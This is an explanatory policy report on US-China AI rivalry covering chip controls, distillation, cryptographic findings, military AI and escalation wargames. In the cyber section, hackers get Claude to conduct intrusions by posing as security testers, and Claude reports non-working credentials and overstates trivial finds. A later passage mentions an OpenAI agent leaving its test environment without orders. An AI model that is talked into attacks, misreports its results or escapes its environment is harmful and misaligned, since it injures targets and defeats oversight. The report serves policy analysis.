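BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that no earlier BIS rule had come from outside the bureau. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing to Chinese firms.

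The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A lab's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. So even if each new Kimi model came as close to the frontier as the last, Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months, a sizable addition to a Chinese lag that has averaged seven months.

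But Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, and the rule allows for licenses. The company's losses will depend on how many licenses the bureau grants and how well data centers check their customers' identities. A customer can hide behind a shell company, as Huawei did when it bought dies from TSMC. In an early sign that data centers expect to lose business, The Business Times reports that those in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. It also reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19, but rents change for many reasons, so the drop alone is weak evidence.

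### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The most useful answers include the reasoning that led to them. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model, in breach of its terms of use.

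In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of similar conduct.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They alleged that the six companies had taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. Some of the requests allegedly went through gray-market intermediaries that hid their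 origin. The agencies also thought that the Chinese government probably knew, which extended the complaint to Beijing.

China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States. The ministry said that calling it an attack was a double standard, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

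The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts and hidden requests. The boldest American claim is that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' AI development. The published volumes neither prove nor refute this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. But a small set of excellent answers can improve a model a lot in the last stages of training, when it learns to reason and follow instructions.

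Better evidence of how much distillation helps comes from American labs' efforts to restrict it. They have closed accounts and added technical safeguards, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. It missed the date partly because the safeguards have become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. If the account is accurate, distillation had been saving Z.AI at least some months, though the company was also short of computing.

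Distillation matters for chip policy because it is partly a substitute for chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the American chip curbs. An American lab uses a great deal of computing to find out how a model can solve hard problems, and a competitor that copies the answers can skip part of that work. Since November, Chinese labs have faced pressure on chips and distillation at once, which is probably harder on them than either restriction would be alone.

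### Would a larger American lead make AI safer?

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American developers time to be careful. Suppose a lab has finished a powerful model and its testers want two more months to look for dangerous behavior. The lab can wait and still be ahead if its nearest competitor is eight months behind, but it would lose first place if the competitor is one month behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), favoring a lead long enough to use some of it for safety work.

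OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually closer to one another in capability than to any Chinese lab, so a lab that waits two months risks losing customers to an American rival. Keeping China eight months behind does not remove that pressure, but it does make it easier for Washington to require all American labs to slow down together, since they could do so without China overtaking them. The lead is therefore useful for safety mainly if policymakers in Washington intend to use it that way, and chip controls alone do not ensure that they do.

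A lead may also protect people outside the labs. If it takes others several months to match an American model that finds software flaws, American companies can repair many of the flaws first. Bessent seems to have meant something similar when he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Anthropic adds that a distilled copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. An open-weight copy would be worse, because no company could withdraw it later.

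BIS justifies the rental rule by listing what advanced models could help China's armed forces and intelligence services do, including designing weapons, spying through computer networks and spreading disinformation. The rule would limit both the training of such models and the number of copies a Chinese user could run on rented chips. It is less likely to affect the People's Liberation Army directly, since a cautious military would probably not send secret data to a data center in Malaysia. It would instead affect the army indirectly, by restricting the civilian companies whose models the army might later use on its own machines.

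The argument would be stronger if Washington applied it consistently. Washington can't easily claim that 758 rented chips threaten national security while approving 150,000 for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's own list. Beijing's import limits, not American policy, kept most of those chips out of China.

### A separate Chinese industry, and less trust

Critics reply that controls push Chinese companies toward their own chips, as Huang argued in 2025. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

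DeepSeek has since provided some support for the critics. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, the news site TechNode reported. DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run models on Ascend chips, which may matter as much as the traffic. A large part of the reason customers stay with Nvidia is that they have spent years learning its software and building on it, and companies that can reuse DeepSeek's code have less reason to stay.

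The statement is about running a finished model, though, which is easier than training a new one. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks with few failures, and DeepSeek's announcement doesn't show that Huawei's chips can do this for frontier models. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Moonshot's dependence on foreign data centers also suggests that Huawei cannot yet supply everyone who needs chips.

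The H200 episode also complicates the critics' case. Washington offered China a strong chip in 2026, and Beijing rationed it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had hoped that relaxing the controls would keep Chinese buyers dependent on American technology, but it did not. Earlier controls had probably helped persuade Beijing that American supply was unreliable, and a few licenses were unlikely to change that view. The controls very likely accelerated the growth of a separate Chinese industry, but lifting them now would do little to stop it.

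The damage to trust is harder to measure. The United States published the rental rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. BIS presented it as a logical extension of existing controls, much as it had presented the affiliates rule of September 2025 as a fix. After the affiliates rule, officials in Washington very likely expected Beijing to object, so the rental rule looks like a deliberate but mild escalation. China's Foreign Ministry said it would "do what is necessary" to protect the country's rights, and the Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

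Yet Beijing's response was much milder than in October 2025. Xi met Trump as planned, and China kept its restrictions on critical minerals suspended. Beijing may care less about rental contracts than about thousands of Chinese companies' access to American goods, which the affiliates rule had threatened. Chinese leaders also had a tariff deal to finish in Miami. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that farm trade could help build mutual trust. The damage may show up later, for instance if Chinese officials share less in the AI dialogue, where it is unsettled whether export controls should be on the agenda.

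### The chip measures in the defense bill

Congress may soon make some of the restrictions harder to trade away. It has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach measures that might not pass alone. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported in July that the 2027 bill included three measures on exports to China. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips. In their original versions, the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where an exported chip is, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines.

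By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let congressional leaders add three export-control bills to the final package. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the final text, and Trump had to sign it.

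The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. At first the ban would change little, because the administration does not license such sales now. Its main effect would be on bargaining. Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip into China, and his administration has twice suspended the affiliates rule as part of the trade truce. A president can quickly suspend a regulation but would need Congress to change a ban set by law. American negotiators would therefore have less to offer in the next round of talks, and Beijing would have less reason to make concessions in the hope of getting better chips.

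## The AI-run cyber campaign disclosed in November 2025

The disputes over chips and distillation are about who can build powerful models, but hackers can use models that others have built. On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to run much of a spying campaign against companies and governments. Beijing rejected the accusation, and security researchers argued over how much of the work the model had done.

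### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins and did not name the victims. The hackers chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data, stopping at a few points for their approval. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers posed as security firms testing defenses.

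Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

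These estimates leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people had built the software that directed Claude and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Claude also reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims. AI mainly gave the campaign speed and scale, and Graham said it used no fundamentally new techniques.

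Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days the company closed the hackers' accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities.

### The case against China

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" but did not explain why in its report. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency. He said the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. He added that there was further evidence he could not disclose.

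The overlap with earlier groups is probably the strongest of these clues, but outsiders cannot check it. Office hours are weak evidence, since anyone who wanted to look Chinese could work the same hours. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said the next day that he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

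Several security researchers also wanted more evidence. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that help other organizations find the same intruder. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get results from the models that nobody else could, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that people seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that favor their own companies, were playing him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up.

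Anthropic had an interest in the story, as Graham used the same testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But the company was also admitting that hackers had fooled its model, and most critics questioned how new or autonomous the campaign was, not whether China was behind it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own system, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job. Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that Chinese hackers were using its AI against targets in Vietnam, so the choice was not unusual.

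The claim about autonomy looks stronger a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every type of attacker it investigated now delegates attacks to AI in this way, from lone individuals to a suspected Russian state group that targeted more than 20 organizations. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, but anyone can now download free software that automates an attack in much the same way.

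### How an intrusion could escalate

If an American power company found an intruder in its network during a week of tension over Taiwan, it might not be able to tell whether the intruder was a spy studying the grid or a saboteur planning to shut it down. Both need much the same access, and the difference may not be visible until the saboteur acts. Even a thorough investigation may not settle the question. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, but it could see only what happened on Claude.

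The two governments already have a dispute of this kind. In 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a conflict. American media later reported that Chinese officials had indicated at a private meeting that China was behind such attacks and that American military support for Taiwan was the cause. Lin, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called this "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025). The ministry has also cited a Chinese institute's finding that Volt Typhoon was really an international ransomware gang. Washington and Beijing still do not publicly agree on who carried out the intrusions or why.

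In a crisis the power company's engineers and the government might have only hours. Attackers using AI can move much faster than investigators:

| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's work on one stage of an attack, 2025 | 1 to 4 hours | Anthropic |
| From one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems, in a later criminal case | about 3 hours | Anthropic |
| From the first confirmed attack to detection, 2025 | up to 2 weeks | House Committee on Homeland Security |
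| Anthropic's investigation, 2025 | 10 days | Anthropic |
| From detection to public accusation, 2025 | about 2 months | The Star |

A president who had to respond within hours would therefore be acting on a guess about who was responsible, and AI has made guessing harder. An operation against 30 organizations used to suggest a state with many skilled hackers, but Anthropic's 2026 report warns that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack. The intruder could be a criminal gang, or a third country that would gain from a clash between the United States and China. It could even be an AI agent that had left its test environment without orders, as an OpenAI agent did in 2026.

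The best evidence may also belong to a private company. In 2025 Anthropic saw the hackers' instructions to Claude, which a government would normally struggle to get. But Anthropic probably alerted the hackers by closing their accounts, and a company could do this before intelligence officers had learned what they wanted to know. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels between AI labs and the government. Even with such channels, Washington might have to rely on evidence from a company that competes with Chinese labs when accusing Beijing, which would give Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the charge.

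If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company sees their instructions. This complicates Bessent's warning of November 20, 2026, about Chinese models in cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne, he did not say which models were involved or who was using them. Since many Chinese models are open-weight, the use of one in an attack is no more evidence of a Chinese attacker than the use of Claude was of an American one.

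Hacking has rarely led to armed force. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Officials linked the hackers to China, but the United States did not respond militarily. Governments expect other states to spy on them. An intrusion is more dangerous if it is discovered during a crisis, when leaders already fear an attack and may see waiting as the riskier choice.

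### Weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026, the same problem of telling defense from attack came up in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove that software updates or bank instructions are genuine. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods.

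Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a new signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, neither of which threatened systems in use. The December findings were more sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs had not broken encryption but had told officials that they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs had complied.

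Either country could use such weaknesses to read the other's communications or, in some cases, to pass off malicious software as a genuine update. Old messages are also at risk, because intelligence services can store encrypted traffic until they are able to read it, and better encryption will not protect what they have already copied. The United States may have an advantage if finishing an attack takes a lot of compute.

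A public warning about weak encryption also informs rival states. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged a faster move to post-quantum methods, with the backing of eight technology companies. Two days later the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the news in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). Chinese mathematicians now know that there are weaknesses to find, and the advice to replace older methods suggests where to look. Officials in Beijing may also suspect that the NSA will exploit the weaknesses before others can repair them. But without a warning, banks and hospitals would have had less reason to hurry. The remedy is also public, so Chinese organizations can adopt stronger encryption too.

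Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, opposes slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems people use. But she argues that cryptography became strong because experts kept trying to break it, and that no one can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs. If American labs stop looking for flaws, an adversary may find them first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

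She is right that an American pause would not prevent independent discovery. A pause could help against theft, since there would be less to steal, but it would also delay defenders in learning what they need to replace. Defenders already have little time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If Chinese labs stay about seven months behind, they could have similar abilities by about the middle of that year, or somewhat later because the American models were unreleased. Many other organizations will probably take longer to switch. Continuing the research under tight security seems better than stopping it.

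### What the 2015 agreement suggests about limits

The two governments have agreed on a limit in cyberspace before. In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They left out ordinary spying on governments, which neither intended to give up. Washington had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking the year before and was threatening sanctions, so Beijing had a reason to make a deal.

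At first the promise seemed to work. The security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But they had begun to fall about a year before the agreement, and Xi's reorganization of the military may explain part of the decline. By late 2018, with a trade war under way, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. That December the United States charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with the Ministry of State Security.

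The 2025 campaign shows how hard it would be to enforce the same promise now. The hackers targeted technology companies and chemical manufacturers. They broke the agreement if they worked for the Chinese state and meant to pass what they stole to Chinese firms, but not if they only wanted intelligence, and outsiders do not know which it was.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was "highly likely" to frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the warning and called for new international rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Both countries had already accepted a UN norm in 2015 against deliberately damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime, but hiding in a power grid without damaging it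 does not clearly violate that norm.

The United States and China could not agree to ban all spying, because both value it and neither would let the other inspect its networks. They might more plausibly agree to stay out of a short list of systems, such as those of hospitals and water suppliers. Any intrusion there would break the rule, so the victim would not have to prove whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. It would still have to prove who the intruder was, and either government could blame criminals using a downloaded AI model.

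## Autonomous weapons and decision aids in a Taiwan crisis

The American and Chinese militaries are putting AI into weapons and software that helps officers choose targets. They are most likely to use these systems against each other around Taiwan, where a war would probably begin with jamming and cyberattacks and involve very large numbers of drones.

### What the United States is building

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The plan was to spread American firepower across many small machines that commanders could accept losing, so that China might have to fire an expensive missile at each one.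 The Pentagon chose systems including the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles over a battlefield before diving onto its target.

By the summer of 2025 the military had fielded only hundreds of these systems, a former defense official said. The Pentagon then moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to shorten the time between learning a lesson in combat and redesigning a drone, and he cited the example of Ukraine (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice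 of commander by January 7 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The budget has grown even faster than the organization. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in fiscal 2027, including $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion for defenses against them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more. Replicator's 2025 request was $500 million, less than a hundredth of the Drone Dominance request, though the newer figure also covers logistics and staff. The Army alone plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or around $2,900 each.

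Many drones at that price would be useless in a war over Taiwan unless they were already on the island. The C-100, a small helicopter-like drone that the Pentagon chose for Replicator, has a range of a little over 10 kilometers, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Underwater drones can travel much farther. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes a wargame in which they showed promise for scouting, dealing with mines and attacking in chokepoints. But they were vulnerable in the shallow strait, and Garlauskas judged them useful but not decisive.

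Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center written around the end of 2024, estimated that the fully autonomous weapons Taiwan's defense would require were at least five years away. According to the study, the Pentagon wants them because China would jam radio links, and a drone that has to wait for an operator's instructions may then be useless.

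AI is already common in American headquarters. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps officers assign weapons to them. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A Pentagon official said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). CSET reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. A newer tool uses AI agents to offer commanders fresh target options "within seconds", according to Tucker (2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). Scale AI has been developing a planning aid, Thunderforge, for the American command responsible for the Pacific.

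### What China is building

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to become "intelligentized", with AI in its sensors, headquarters and weapons. In its 2019 defense white paper, Beijing described this kind of warfare as on the horizon. At a military parade in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones, and the same month its air force exhibited a drone converted from the J-6, a retired fighter. Converted jets like this could force Taiwan to use up its air-defense missiles. In January 2026, Chinese state television described a trial in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. Parades and television programs are partly advertising, so they are better evidence of the PLA's goals than of how well these systems would work under jamming.

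In purchasing records from 2023 and 2024, CSET counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military, many of them to civilian companies and universities. Some of the research uses commercial language models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on DeepSeek's model. They said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. The quality of those assessments is harder to establish, because the Chinese military has not fought a major war since 1979 and has little combat data to check them against.

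That inexperience also gives the PLA a reason to want command aids. For about a decade, its own publications have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions in battle. Software might help a weak commander, but such a commander is also less likely to notice its errors. The Communist Party, however, keeps tight political control of the army and may be no more willing to hand decisions to a program than to a junior officer.

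The two countries' programs also worsen the security dilemma. The Belfer Center warned that Replicator could set off an arms race in autonomous weapons that would ultimately favor Beijing, because China has more industrial capacity, a strong commercial drone industry and lower costs.

### A collision during a blockade

The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan. Beijing would probably announce stricter customs inspections rather than a blockade. Its coast guard would then board merchant ships near Taiwan's main ports while the navy waited farther out. China practiced taking up these positions in October 2024 with 153 aircraft and 43 ships, and rehearsed blocking ports again in December 2025.

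Suppose that a week into such a blockade, an American uncrewed boat monitoring the port of Kaohsiung collides at night with a Chinese one, which sinks. No one ordered the collision, and no one is hurt. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Here the first three are over within seconds. What happens next depends on the response, and several things could make that response worse.

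A sunken drone doesn't require an immediate response. Even the Hainan collision of 2001, which killed a pilot, ended in diplomacy. But the officers on duty may believe they have very little time. Their software can produce targets in seconds, and if they assume that the other side's can too, they may fear losing ships if they wait. Chinese short-range missiles can reach Taiwan in about eight minutes. Software that sorts evidence quickly could also give leaders more time to think. The pressure to act quickly would become severe mainly if the collision coincided with other signs of an attack, such as the jamming of satellites.

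Other machines nearby may respond before any officer does. The American boats might be programmed to close in on a damaged boat and protect it. Chinese drones might treat the approaching boats as hostile and jam them. If the jamming cut their communications, the American boats might switch to a defensive mode and turn on their targeting radar, which Chinese ships could classify as preparation to fire. Each rule is sensible by itself, but no one planned how the rules would interact. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions the fear that such interactions could produce "flash wars".

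The term recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive the American stock market down by nearly 1,000 points in minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall. An exchange can impose a pause on everyone who trades there, but nobody can impose one on two navies. Each navy would have to build pauses into its own machines without knowing whether the other had done the same.

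The best reason to doubt the flash-war scenario is that leaders would probably not let these boats fire without human approval. The Belfer Center argues that an American president is unlikely to authorize fully autonomous weapons in a blockade, because they would offer no clear advantage over crewed or remotely piloted ones and programmers would struggle to make them neither too aggressive nor too passive. This argument is persuasive for the first days of a crisis, but less so if jamming cuts the links to semi-autonomous weapons and commanders have to choose between autonomous weapons and none.

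An uncrewed boat is also a much weaker warning than a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard, because everyone knows that Washington would find it hard to ignore the sailors' deaths. Washington could declare that its boats will fire on any ship that crosses a certain line, but the Belfer Center points out that Beijing might think this a bluff and test it a little at a time. In the example, American officers might wonder whether the collision was such a test.

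However, governments forgive the loss of a drone much more easily than the loss of a crew, and past incidents are fairly encouraging. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, and Washington did not respond with force. This tolerance may lead governments to take more risks with drones and so cause more collisions, but it makes each collision less dangerous. For the boats off Kaohsiung, the best protection against escalation is probably that nobody died.

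Now suppose that on the second day a targeting program flags a group of Chinese ships as preparing to attack. Even a good program's warnings would often be wrong, because real preparations are rare. Say one movement in 100 is a real preparation, and the program flags 95% of those and 5% of routine movements. Out of 10,000 movements, it will flag 95 real preparations and 495 routine movements, so about one warning in six is correct. An officer who has heard that the program is "95% accurate" may trust its warnings far more than that rate justifies.

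People have died because crews trusted such systems. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Human judgment can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the airliner was diving toward them, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a computer warning of incoming American missiles.

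An officer who approves targets from Maven may have to make far more judgments than Petrov, who had to judge one alarm, particularly if 20 people now do the work of 2,000. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who wrote a response to Sisson, says that in many systems with nominal human oversight, people do little more than approve what the machine proposes. Trump and Xi have both said they want humans involved in military decisions, but an officer clicking "approve" every few seconds would arguably meet that standard.

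Forgery could complicate the crisis further. A fake video might show the American boat ramming a fishing vessel and leaving its crew to drown, or someone might imitate an admiral's voice on the radio and order a ship to open fire. The false order would probably fail because militaries authenticate important orders with codes, but the weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found could eventually make that protection less reliable. Early fakes also had little effect; a forged video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender fooled few people in March 2022.

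The drowning video is the greater danger, because it could anger millions of people before either government had examined it. Leaders might know from their own sensor data that the video was false, yet still feel pressure to act. Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. The American boat's recording might be the best proof that the collision was an accident, but Beijing could call it a fabrication. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon who also responded to Sisson, suggests that the two governments promise never to imitate each other's official communications and agree on ways to verify voice and text messages.

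Any one of these problems alone would be unlikely to turn the sinking of a drone into a war. Two at once would be much more dangerous, for example if jamming cut off the boats that could have checked a warning of attack, and a false warning arrived just afterward.

### What wargames and simulations have found

The collision is hypothetical, but researchers have tested parts of the scenario. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, drew on a wargame with human players and simulated autonomous forces. The players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and sometimes changed the setting to show resolve. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially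 attempts to calm a conflict. However, replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The study was exploratory, and a single game can show that escalation could happen this way but not how often it would. The study also predates the use of language models as military advisers.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from sending a message to a nuclear attack. The simulations began in a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. Countries built up their arms even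 in the neutral situation, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

These models are old, and a later experiment suggests that their behavior was easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier study's wargame design with two simple, nontechnical interventions and found much less escalation. Militaries that configure their software carefully could therefore make a model less prone to escalate, but a careless or hurried configuration could make it more aggressive without its users noticing.

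*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, which neither of the other two experiments did. The experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. The researchers then asked the models to simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions.

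The models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, which shows that a model is a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree. Later writers sometimes cite this study as proof that models are much more aggressive than experts, but the results do not justify so strong a claim.

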